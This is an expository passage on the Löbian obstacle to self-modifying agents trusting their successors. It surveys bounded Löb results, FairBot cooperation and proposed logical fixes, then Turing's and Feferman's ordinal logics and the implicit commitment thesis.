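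If T proves "for every k, Prov_f(k)(p(k)) → p(k)", then there is a number K such that T proves "for every k greater than K, p(k)".

How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof T needs to show that another proof exists. Let E(m) be a number of characters that is enough for T to prove that any given m-character proof exists. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed E(c log k). Critch expects that E(m) need only be proportional to m in practical theorem provers, because a program can check a well-indexed proof in time proportional to its length. In that case f need only grow faster than log k.

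The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem, with bounds on proof length added. In place of L it uses a statement ψ(k), equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. For large k, a proof of ψ(k) within g(k) characters would yield a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters, and the assumption then gives p(k). T therefore has a single proof, of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Adding a line that contains a particular k, which takes roughly log k characters, gives a proof of ψ(k) for that k. For large enough k, the total length is less than g(k), so ψ(k) has a short enough proof and p(k) follows.

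If p(k) is 0 = 1 for every k, and f(k) is k, the assumption is Con(T) and the conclusion is a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem therefore still holds under the limit on length.

The same steps work for a single action b and a single length limit n. Suppose T has an m-character proof of Prov_n(Good(b)) → Good(b), where m is a small enough fraction of n, and suppose E(m) is proportional to m. Then T has a proof of Good(b) that is not much longer than m characters. So a short certificate exists only for an action that also has a short proof. If T cannot prove an action good, the length of any certificate for it must be at least a fixed fraction of n, the length of the longest proofs A0 may use.

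With a limit on proof length, the proof the parent needs exists, but its length grows with the successor's search, so the obstacle therefore remains. A parent might have the resources to produce that proof for a successor that reasons only as far as the parent can, but it would usually aim to build one that reasons much further.

Critch himself applied the theorem to a different problem, in which it helps. Two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, whether each program cooperates depends on what the other does, so one might expect both searches to fail.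 Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none answered correctly at first.

Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k". FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true, and T can prove this for every k. By Critch's theorem, p(k) is true for all sufficiently large k, so the two programs cooperate. An older design, IsMeBot, cooperates only with a program identical to itself, so it defects if the opponent's code has a single extra comment. FairBot can cooperate with programs written quite differently, as long as they also cooperate when they find a suitable proof.

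*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes this work as a solution to the Löbian obstacle that "leans into Löb". It works for FairBot, but it does not let A1 approve A0. FairBot cooperates because it has found a proof that it will, so the proof helps make its own conclusion true. A0's proof that closing a valve will prevent a flood does not help make that true, so A1 would still have to know that T's proofs about the reservoir are correct.

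### Whether trust requires a proof of soundness

The difficulty arises in the most straightforward formal model of a self-modifying agent, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that it will block AI. Their draft also describes agents that avoid it by changing the logic or the conditions under which they act. People rely on one another's proofs every day without first proving that their shared axioms are sound.

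Rogers argues that there was never an obstacle. A1 acts on its own proofs in T even though it cannot prove T sound, so it must already assume that what it proves is true. Rogers calls this assumption a metalogical belief, meaning a belief about the logic that is not a theorem of it. The belief covers proofs in T from any source, so A1 can have a faster program search for proofs and rely on the results.

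Rogers also doubts that logic alone could justify such a belief. Formulas have no bearing on a reservoir or a chessboard until something connects their symbols with objects. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason correctly from its axioms and still reach false conclusions about a real game. Rogers therefore treats soundness as an empirical question. An agent should start by assuming that its reasoning fits its surroundings, test that assumption, and revise its logic or its interpretation when predictions fail.

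The agent could add "T is sound" to its axioms. Rogers wrote that any such addition would make the theory inconsistent, but Demski pointed out that this applies to an axiom that also asserts the soundness of the expanded theory. If T is sound, adding only the soundness of T gives a sound theory T′. An agent with T′ can approve successors that use T but not successors that use T′, so it still cannot approve a copy of itself.

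The other option is to leave the belief out of the axioms. Demski objected that the agent is then the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, and their proofs still apply to it. Rogers accepted the mathematics but disputed its relevance, arguing that a definition of trust must be faulty if it prevents an agent from trusting itself. LessWrong's reference entry *Tiling Agents* uses the definition Rogers rejects, in which trust between agents with the same axioms comes from a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true. Demski defined trust by behavior, so that A trusts B if A willingly relies on B for critical tasks. Rogers replied that whether B will act on its proofs as promised is a separate problem.

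Rogers is right about a successor that only looks for proofs. If A0 sends each proof back and A1 checks it before acting, A1 never needs the reflection principle. But in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, A0 acts on proofs that A1 has not seen, and A1's rule requires a proof that building A0 is good. That proof must be in T, so it cannot use a belief that T does not prove. Someone has to change the rule, for instance to let A1 build any agent that acts only on proofs in T.

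This permission lets A1 build the original A0, but not an agent that has the same permission, because such an agent no longer acts only on T-proofs. This is the same difficulty as with T and T′, except that it now concerns the agent's rule instead of its axioms. A permission to build exact copies would avoid the difficulty but would be as fragile as IsMeBot, because it would not cover a copy with one bug corrected. A designer could instead extend the permission to every agent that follows the same rule. The designer would then have to judge whether that rule is safe, because A1 has no proof that it is.

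Demski later withdrew part of the criticism, saying that it had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and that the original draft claims only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. Another reader concluded that an agent can't establish that any agent's reasoning is sound, including its own. The same reader suggested placing the successor inside a verifier, with further verifiers around any agents it builds. If the verifier checks that every action comes with a valid T-proof, it enforces the rule that A0 already follows and that A1 can confirm from A0's code. A1 still has no proof that an action with a valid T-proof is good.

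## Ways for an agent to trust an equal, and what each costs

A1 may act only after finding a T-proof that the action meets its goal, and T does not prove that everything it proves is true. To let A1 build A0, a designer has to change A1's rule, its axioms or the claim A1 must prove. All three kinds of change have been tried, and each has a drawback.

### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

The smallest change is to let A1 act on a T-proof of Prov_T(Good(b)) as well as on a T-proof of Good(b). Weaver considers this rule for an agent with a helper that searches for T-proofs and reports when it finds one. The agent knows from the helper's code that a report means a T-proof exists, so it can act without seeing the proof. The rule also helps when an agent has a short argument that a proof exists but could never write the proof out.

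If T is sound, the rule adds no new theorems, because whenever T proves Prov_T(φ), a proof of φ in T exists. The matching axiom, Prov_T(φ) → φ, is stronger. Adding it for every φ, with provability now meaning provability in the enlarged theory, makes that theory inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The rule applies only after T proves Prov_T(φ), whereas the axiom also applies in an argument that merely supposes φ is provable. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the axiom this way when it supposes that L is provable, a step the rule does not allow.

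The rule is harmless only if T proves no false Σ1 sentences. If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), it proves that it is inconsistent and therefore that every sentence has a T-proof, so A1 could do anything.

The proofs that the rule refers to must also not use the rule themselves. Let R be T with the added rule "from Prov_R(φ), infer φ", so that proofs in R may use it. R is inconsistent:

1. Any R-proof of Prov_R(φ) becomes an R-proof of φ with one more line. R can verify this, so it proves Prov_R(Prov_R(φ)) → Prov_R(φ).
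2. This is an instance of R's own reflection principle, for the sentence Prov_R(φ). By Löb's theorem, R proves Prov_R(φ).
3. By the added rule, R proves φ, whatever φ is.

The designers of Nuprl, a proof assistant, had to avoid this problem. Each use of Nuprl's reflection rule has a level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*).

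A designer could make a similar mistake in defining safety. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it meets the goal or if T proves it acceptable. From this definition alone, T proves "if T proves b acceptable, then b is acceptable". By Löb's theorem, T then proves every action acceptable. The harmless rule avoids this because Good(b) means that the goal is met, whatever T proves.

Weaver describes two situations that the harmless rule cannot handle, one of which involves a claim about all numbers. Suppose an agent with PA may open a valve only if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA proves that each case has a PA-proof, but it cannot prove the general statement. Since PA is sound, it also does not prove that the general statement has a PA-proof. The rule therefore does not allow the agent to open the valve, although anyone who trusted PA would open it.

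In the other situation, which Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, T proves "φ or Prov_T(φ)" without proving either half. Gödel's sentence G is an example. T proves that G is equivalent to ¬Prov_T(G), so by elementary logic it also proves "G or Prov_T(G)", but a sound T proves neither G nor Prov_T(G). Someone who trusts T would conclude from either half that G is true.

Weaver shows that deleting every mention of provability from a sentence before deciding what it licenses can turn a theorem into a false statement. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", but deleting "PA proves" leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false.

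Building A0 raises the same problem as the disjunction. A1 can show that A0 will do some action that T proves good, but not which one, so it has no particular sentence to apply the rule to. The rule is enough for a helper that only reports its results, but not for a successor that acts on them.

### An endless tower of theories

Changing the axioms can help A1 approve a successor that acts. The chains of theories that add reflection step by step must end, because their ordinals decrease. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft gives two ways to build endless chains in which every agent can justify switching on the next and no agent falls below a chosen logical strength. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

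One way to build such a chain is to put a condition, or guard, on each reflection axiom. Let D_0, D_1, D_2, ... be theories in which D_n consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the following axiom:

If no number up to n codes a ZF-proof of 0 = 1, then for every x, if D_(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The method that produces Gödel's sentence allows each theory's definition to refer to the next theory. For any particular n, checking the guard is a finite calculation. If ZF is consistent, D_n can carry it out and so has uniform reflection for D_(n+1). An agent with D_0 can therefore approve a successor with D_1, which can approve one with D_2, and so on without end. All of these theories contain PA.

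If ZF has a contradiction with code c, the guards fail from D_c onwards, so the extra axioms are vacuously true and those theories are as sound as PA. The theory before D_c adds reflection for a sound theory, so it is sound too, and the same argument works back to D_0. This reasoning can be formalized in ZF, so ZF + ¬Con(ZF) proves all the axioms of every D_n. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF + ¬Con(ZF) is consistent if ZF is, and therefore so is every D_n.

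The drawback is that every D_n proves that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, let E_n be D_n with Con(ZF) as an extra axiom. E_n proves that all the guards hold, so it has reflection for D_(n+1). Since E_n also includes Con(ZF), it proves that D_(n+1) does not refute Con(ZF), and therefore that E_(n+1) is consistent. Now let V be PA plus the claim "some E_n is consistent". V proves that this E_n proves V's extra claim, and hence that V is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, V is inconsistent, so PA proves that no E_n is consistent. Each D_n therefore refutes Con(ZF).

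This false theorem does no harm if the goal is a Π1 sentence, such as "the agent never enters a forbidden state". But if the goal is for an outlet to open eventually, the agent might set it to open only when a search finds a contradiction in ZF. D_n proves that this plan works, even though the outlet will never open if ZF is consistent.

### A counter in the axioms

Parametric polymorphism, an idea of Benya Fallenstein's, lets both agents use exactly the same theory. It adds to PA's language a constant k, which stands for some unspecified number. The theory, P, has PA's axioms and a weakened form of reflection for every formula φ:

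If k > 0 and P proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1).

Induction shows that these axioms are true for every number k. If k is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose they are true when k is n. Then everything P proves is also true when k is n. Now let k be n + 1. If P proves φ(k), then φ(n) is true. Since n is k − 1, the new axioms are true here too. P is therefore consistent.

If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to "if k > 0, then P is consistent". This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because P is true when k is 0 and so cannot prove that k > 0.

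For the reservoir, let Good(b, k) mean that after the agent does b, the reservoir does not overflow for k steps. Both agents do b only after finding a P-proof of Good(b, k). If handing over to A0 takes one safe step, A1 can argue as follows:

1. A0 does an action c only if P proves Good(c, k).
2. If k is 0, there is nothing to show.
3. If k > 0, the weakened axiom gives Good(c, k − 1), so the reservoir does not overflow for k − 1 steps after A0 acts.
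4. Adding the step for the handover gives k steps without an overflow.

This proves Good(b, k), where b is the action of building A0. A0 and every later agent can use the same argument to approve their own copies. Since P is true for every value of k, a P-proof of Good(b, k) guarantees that the reservoir never overflows.

The goal has to divide into steps so that each handover can use one up. The goal "the outlet eventually opens" does not divide this way. If A0 has a P-proof of it, A1 can infer only "if k > 0, the outlet opens", which does not satisfy A1's rule.

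Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in HOL4. HOL4 is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. Its logic is called HOL, for higher-order logic. They used one copy of this logic, outer HOL, to prove theorems about a second copy, inner HOL.

Earlier work had proved in HOL4 that every theorem of inner HOL is true in every model, which is a structure of sets that satisfies the axioms. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, Kumar had also shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory. But the truth of φ in a model implies φ itself only if φ has its usual meaning in that model. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code to build a suitable model for any given φ and to prove that the meanings match. HOL4 can then prove "if inner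 HOL proves φ, then φ".

If HOL could prove this without a further assumption, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that HOL has a type, its counterpart of a set, whose size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. A set of this size is uncountable, has more members than any smaller set has subsets, and cannot be divided into smaller sets unless there are as many of those sets as the original has members. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists.

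Assuming that one inaccessible cardinal exists is enough for an operating system whose updates cannot change its procedure for accepting updates. If updates can change that procedure, each new version might need to use reflection again, but proofs in inner HOL cannot use the assumption because it is available only in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a nested series of inaccessible cardinals. With t + 1 of them, a proof in outer HOL can rely on an inner proof that assumes t.

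Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof of this statement:

For every t, if there are t nested inaccessibles, then Safe(t, v).

Outer HOL infers Safe(t, v) from such a proof, assuming t + 1 inaccessibles. Here t plays the same role as the counter k. Installing v is itself an update, so if the rest of the original system is safe, the whole system is safe for t + 1 updates under the same assumption. The original system therefore meets the standard it sets for v, and later versions can use the same argument.

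Concluding that the original system is safe for any number of updates requires assuming that there are t nested inaccessibles for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of inaccessible that set theorists often study, provides a model of HOL in which this assumption holds. They left verifying an actual self-modifying system to future work.

### Assertible instead of true

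Weaver's own proposal handles both the claim about all numbers and the disjunction. He adds to PA a predicate □, read as "is assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. The main axioms are:

- φ → □φ.
- If □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- If □φ(n) for every n, then □(for every n, φ(n)).

The converse of the first axiom, □φ → φ, would lead to a contradiction. Let M be a sentence equivalent to ¬□M. If M were true, the first axiom would give □M and the equivalence would give ¬□M, so ¬M is a theorem. But from ¬M and □M → M, the system could derive ¬□M, and therefore M. The system must also do without the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain □. Otherwise, it could use "either □M or ¬□M" to prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

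Let W be this system plus an axiom saying that all the other axioms are assertible. W proves that every theorem of W is assertible. The proof follows ZF's proof that PA is sound, with "assertible" in place of "true".

W also proves □Con(W). For every n, W proves that W proves "n does not code a contradiction in W", so each of these sentences is assertible. The axiom about "for every n" then makes the general statement, Con(W), assertible too. But W does not prove Con(W), because it cannot infer that a sentence is true from its being assertible.

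To use these theorems, Weaver changes the rule for acting so that whenever φ licenses an action, □φ does too. In the example of the valve and the Goodstein sequences, an agent with W can show that the claim about each n is provable. It can then conclude that each of these claims is assertible, and from this that the general claim is assertible. The agent can also infer □φ from "φ or Prov_W(φ)", because each half implies □φ. The problem with deleting "provable" does not return, because W cannot derive □(φ → ψ) from "if □φ, then □ψ".

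The agent goes from "assertible" to action without a proof in W that the action is good, so the justification has to come from outside W. Weaver proves that if the arithmetical axioms are true, W never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, nor that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on. Consistent axioms alone would not be enough. If W starts from PA + ¬Con(PA), it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the new rule would then allow any action that 0 = 1 licenses.

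Delegating action is still harder. Weaver suggests, as one option, letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a program that rewrites itself, this would mean protecting some parts of its code from change.

His construction for a successor that does act uses an infinite list of constants κ1, κ2, κ3, ..., each of which is, by axiom, one more than the next. A1 may act if it proves that the goal is assertible κ1 times over, written as κ1 boxes in front of the goal. A0 needs only κ2 boxes, one fewer. If A0 has a proof, A1 can infer that what A0 proved is assertible, which adds the box needed to satisfy A1's rule.

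No actual whole numbers can decrease forever in this way. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and large enough numbers satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number. Since the constants have no definite values, he regards the agents' rules as effectively equivalent. He doubts that delegation has any standard solution without a fundamental change to the problem.

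### Giving up an axiom of belief

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* approaches the obstacle through logics of belief and knowledge. Bφ means "the agent believes φ" and Kφ means "the agent knows φ". The most widely used logic of belief has close counterparts of the three properties of Prov_T. The agent believes every theorem; if it believes both φ and "if φ then ψ", it believes ψ; and if it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ (positive introspection). The logic also has an axiom that the agent does not believe contradictions.

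Ahrenbach argues that a realistic agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, so Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs. The axiom against contradictory beliefs is equivalent to B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. The agent believes this implication because it is an axiom, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom.

Ahrenbach's logics drop positive introspection. They also omit negative introspection, the principle that an agent that doesn't believe φ believes that it doesn't, because it would bring positive introspection back. Instead, one logic requires that if the agent believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ. A weaker version requires only that if the agent believes φ, it does not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach gives a small model in which the axioms hold and Löb's theorem for belief fails.

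But the logics are still inconsistent for agents that can form any self-referential sentence, because they keep Kφ → φ and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let S be a sentence equivalent to ¬KS. If KS held, S would be true, and so KS would be false. This proves ¬KS, and therefore S. Since S is a theorem, the agent knows it, so KS holds, which contradicts ¬KS. The argument doesn't use positive introspection.

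A program that searches for proofs cannot give up positive introspection, because Prov_T has the corresponding property. Ahrenbach presents his logics as models of agents that interact with the world without perfect information, rather than agents that deal only in mathematical proof. The logics have no rule for approving a successor. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that agents that reason with probabilities also escape the obstacle, but Demski notes in *Understanding Trust* that Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile.

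### Proving that later proofs will exist

James Payor's 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* changes what the agent has to prove. The post uses a puzzle in which someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept a broad range of successors, but every later program in the chain must also take the chocolate.

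An earlier post on the puzzle, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, includes a solution by someone it calls Wei. Program X takes the chocolate, and it accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. X accepts a copy of itself. Since PA is sound, if X accepts Y and Y accepts Z, then X would also accept Z, so Z takes the chocolate. The limitation is that no successor can accept a program that X would reject.

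Payor begins with a more direct definition, in which a program is good if it takes the chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on. Bot takes the chocolate, and it accepts a program Y if T proves that Y is good. For Bot to accept its own copy, T would have to prove that every program T proves good is good. Applied to a program that refuses the chocolate, that claim implies that T is consistent, so T does not prove the claim.

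In the new definition, X is good if it takes the chocolate and, for each successor Y that it accepts, T has a proof that Y is good in the same sense. The new Bot accepts Y if T has such a proof. To accept its copy, Bot must show that whenever the copy accepts Y, T proves that Y is good, which is just a description of the code they share.

This definition refers to its own provability, as does the careless definition that makes every action acceptable. But Payor's definition also requires X to take the chocolate, so a program that refuses it is never good. A reader suggested that several predicates might satisfy the definition, in which case agents using different ones would not trust each other. The reader later withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem implies that T proves all such predicates equivalent.

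If T is sound, the new definition guarantees that the whole chain takes the chocolate. Each program's proof shows that the next one takes it and that T has a proof for whatever successor comes after that. T cannot prove that the whole chain takes the chocolate, and the guarantee fails for some consistent theories. For example, if T is PA + ¬Con(PA), it proves that every statement has a T-proof, so the new Bot would accept a program that takes the chocolate but accepts any successor at all.

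Payor shows that the new Bot accepts the original Bot and every program the original accepts. The new Bot rejects a program that accepts a program Y upon finding a T-proof that T proves Y good. Acting on such a proof is harmless if T is sound, but for the new Bot to accept this program, T would have to prove that whenever T proves that a proof of Y's goodness exists, one does exist. If Y refuses chocolate, this implies "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent", and by Löb's theorem T would then prove its own inconsistency. Payor says the idea is not new and calls the method brittle, since it works by adding one layer of provability in exactly the right place.

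### Successors with stronger axioms

With all of these methods, an agent can approve a successor that is at best its equal in the actions it can justify. Suppose an agent that reasons in T can approve any successor that acts on proofs in U. If U proves an action good, T can confirm that the proof exists. The agent's argument for trusting all of U's proofs then applies to this one, so the agent could have justified the action itself. With the counter k, the argument uses up one step, so the agent can justify the action one step later, which is when the successor would take it.

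An agent can sometimes approve a successor that has more axioms. W proves that Con(W) is assertible, so it also proves that every theorem of W + Con(W) is assertible. An agent with W could therefore rely on a helper that uses W + Con(W). But the helper's proofs would not license any new actions, because the agent needs only □φ to act. Similarly, P proves Con(P) when k > 0, and when k is 0 there is nothing to show about the reservoir, so adding Con(P) to a successor's axioms allows no new proofs of Good(b, k).

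None of these methods lets an agent based on PA approve a successor that uses ZF. Suppose it could, using P, W, or Payor's definition with T as PA. If ZF had a contradiction, the agent's system would then prove that 0 = 1, that 0 = 1 is assertible, or that 0 = 1 whenever k > 0. ZF proves that none of these happens, because it can prove PA sound and can carry out the arguments for P and W. ZF would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. An agent from the endless tower would reject a successor that uses ZF because the agent's axioms imply that ZF is inconsistent.

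## Adding belief in one's own soundness

None of the repaired agents can approve a successor that justifies more actions than they can, because every repair still requires a proof. A person who believes PA is sound can instead add PA's reflection principle, which PA cannot prove, as a new axiom. With uniform reflection, the enlarged theory proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It still cannot prove its own reflection principle, so the same person can repeat the step.

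Alan Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) explores how far such steps lead if they continue through the infinite ordinals. Turing wanted to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as much as possible.

### Sequences of theories

Starting from a theory T, the sequence has one theory for each ordinal:

- T_0 is T.
- T_(α+1) is T_α plus a statement of trust in T_α.
- If λ is a limit, meaning an ordinal such as ω that has no immediate predecessor, T_λ combines all the earlier theories.

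The statement of trust can be the consistency statement Con(T_α), the sentence-by-sentence reflection principle for T_α, or the uniform reflection principle for T_α. With uniform reflection, the resulting theories are the ones that successive agents used, in descending order, when each agent gave the next one weaker axioms.

If T is sound, every theory in the sequence is sound, because a sound theory's reflection principle is true. But a theory that is consistent and not sound can become inconsistent when a statement of its own consistency is added. Let F be the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Adding Con(F) to F produces a contradiction, so a person who reasons from F and adopts the belief that F is consistent ends up with inconsistent beliefs.

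The infinite steps raise a further problem. Con(T_ω) is a finite sentence, so it has to describe the infinitely many axioms of T_ω through a program that lists T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on. Many programs produce this list, and each gives a different version of Con(T_ω).

The logician Stephen Kleene devised notations for ordinals that record the choice of program. There is a notation for 0, and any notation for α yields one for α + 1. Any program that outputs notations for larger and larger ordinals yields a notation for their limit. Each finite number has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an "ordinal logic", Turing's term, as any uniform, mechanical way of assigning a formal system to each such notation.

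### How Turing's theorem hides the answer

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves the sentence. The sequence can start from PA and add only consistency statements, and a program can compute the notation from the sentence. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true, some sequence of ω + 1 steps proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives the full proof, which shows why this doesn't help anyone find out whether the conjecture is true.

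Let E be a program that, given n, tests whether each even number from 4 up to n is the sum of two primes. If they all pass, E outputs the notation for n. If one fails, E outputs the notation for λ + 1, where λ is whatever E's own outputs are supposed to have as their limit. (Programs can refer to their own code in this way.) T_λ combines the theories that belong to E's outputs. The argument then runs as follows:

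1. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is false. From some point on, E outputs the notation for λ + 1, so T_λ contains T_(λ+1), which has Con(T_λ) as an axiom. T_λ therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
2. PA can reproduce this reasoning, so PA proves that if T_λ is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true.
3. T_(λ+1) contains PA and Con(T_λ), so it proves Goldbach's conjecture.

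None of this uses the statements Con(T_0), Con(T_1), Con(T_2) and so on. If the conjecture is true, E outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, ..., so λ is ω and T_(λ+1) is sound. If the conjecture is false, E doesn't describe an ordinal, and T_(λ+1) is inconsistent, so it proves the conjecture along with everything else. People would need to know whether the conjecture is true before they could know which of these theories they have.

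The same trick works without infinite ordinals. A program can list PA's axioms while it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and add 0 = 1 to the list if it finds one. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the list contains exactly PA's axioms. PA easily proves that if the list is consistent, the conjecture is true. So if the conjecture is true, adding one consistency axiom to PA is enough to prove it, provided the axiom describes PA by this list. In Turing's sequence the trick first becomes possible at step ω, because that is the first step that allows a choice of description.

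Turing wrote that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". His example was Fermat's last theorem, which was unproved at the time. The method would "prove" it if it were true, but only for someone who had already assumed it by accepting a certain formula as a notation for an ordinal. Turing had hoped to use large ordinals with simple notations, but the proof used small ordinals with complicated, artificial ones. He also showed that no program can recognise every correct notation. If one could, it could list them all, and the list would give a notation for an ordinal larger than any on it.

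The theorem also ruled out another of Turing's ideas, measuring a theorem's depth by the ordinal needed to prove it. This measure requires the theory at each step to depend only on the ordinal, not on its notation. But if every notation for ω + 1 gave the same theory, that theory would prove every true Π1 sentence, including its own consistency.

### Feferman's theorem

Turing was mainly interested in sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a program can check the last part. "Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0" is one of these. He expected that adding reflection sentence by sentence would eventually prove all the true ones, but Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that it does not. At every step, the new axioms follow from the previous theory and true Π1 sentences, so every theory in the sequence follows from PA and true Π1 sentences. PA and the true Π1 sentences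 together do not prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so no choice of notation will produce a proof.

Uniform reflection proves it at the first step. Feferman showed that with uniform reflection, every true arithmetical sentence has a proof in the theory of some notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). His proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a much simpler one in three steps:

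1. Given any arithmetical sentence φ, a program can compute an ordering of numbers that has no infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is true. If φ is false, there is an infinite list of values that refutes it, and a program can check each finite part of the list. The finite attempts at such a list form a tree. The ordering puts each attempt after all its extensions, so an attempt that can continue for ever gives an infinite descent.
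2. PA with transfinite induction along this ordering proves φ.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along the ordering, with one extra step at the end, proves the transfinite induction. At each point, the theory can show that earlier theories prove induction up to every lower point, and uniform reflection combines these separate cases into a general statement.

The third step relies on Löb's theorem, which helps this time. Pakhomov and colleagues show in PA that if PA proves their general claim about these theories, then the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the claim.

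As in Turing's proof, a person can trust the resulting theory only after establishing that the ordering has no infinite descent, and that claim is equivalent to φ.

Pakhomov and colleagues also lower Feferman's bound. With Kleene's notations, ordinals below ω^ω are enough to prove all true arithmetical sentences, and no smaller bound works. The exact lengths are different if the sequence may follow any ordering that a program can compute and PA can prove to be a linear order. In that case, length ω^n + 1 is enough to prove any true sentence that begins with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating groups of "for every" and "there exists". When n is at least 1, length ω^n is not always enough.

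They regard any such bound as a negative result. If all arithmetical truths appear before a fixed ordinal, the smallest ordinal at which a sentence appears does not measure the sentence's strength. With natural notations, such as the standard one for the ordinals below ε0, the length of the sequence does reflect strength. But the theories along the standard notation up to ε0 together form one sound theory whose axioms a program can list, so they miss some arithmetical truths even though the sequence continues well past ω^ω.

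Feferman also proved that, along some single paths through Kleene's notations, the theories eventually prove every arithmetical truth. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, and Feferman emphasised that this limits what the results can contribute to knowledge.

### The case for implicit commitment

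The first step of the sequence adds reflection for PA under its usual description, without any trick, and most logicians would accept the result. Their reason cannot be a proof in PA. Feferman argued that a person who accepts a theory has already taken on assumptions that the theory leaves unstated, and that the reflection principle makes them explicit. Philosophers call this the implicit commitment thesis. Walter Dean formulates it as the claim that accepting a theory's axioms commits a person to further statements in its language that the axioms do not prove.

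The thesis is appealing largely because denying it in practice would be strange. Volker Halbach observed that many logicians find it odd, if not incoherent, to accept a theory without believing it consistent. One argument for the thesis is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so all the theorems are true. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this argument needs a theory of truth strong enough to carry out the induction on proofs. Someone who accepts such a theory has explicitly accepted the reflection principle, which the original axioms were not enough to prove.

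In Brauer's own argument, a person is mathematically certain of a statement if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose someone is certain of S's axioms but doubts the reflection principle, "if S proves φ, then φ". There would have to be a plausible scenario in which φ follows from the axioms but is false. One of the axioms would then be false too, which the person has no grounds for thinking possible. So the person is in a position to be certain of the reflection principle as well. Brauer's example of a theory beyond mathematical doubt is Robinson arithmetic.

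This version of the thesis requires the person to accept S under a particular description of its axioms, and the reflection principle must use the same description. This requirement excludes Turing's trick. A person who accepts PA's axioms has not thereby accepted the list that adds 0 = 1 to them if Goldbach's conjecture fails, even if the two lists turn out to be identical.

Brauer's argument has the odd consequence that nobody can be mathematically certain that some ordinary axiom system contains all and only the mathematically certain sentences. Anyone who was certain of this would also be certain that the system is consistent, but the system does not prove its own consistency.

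Brauer defends only sentence-by-sentence reflection and takes no position on the uniform version. This matters more than it might seem, because repeating his step from PA, however often, would never yield the theorem about Goodstein sequences. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, summarise an argument of theirs that does reach uniform reflection, from two assumptions:

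- **Invariance.** Suppose a very weak theory proves that a fast program can turn every S-proof into an S′-proof of the same sentence. Then whoever accepts S′ has all the commitments of someone who accepts S.
- **Reflection.** If a very weak theory proves that φ(n) is an axiom of S for every n, then accepting S brings a commitment to "for every n, φ(n)".

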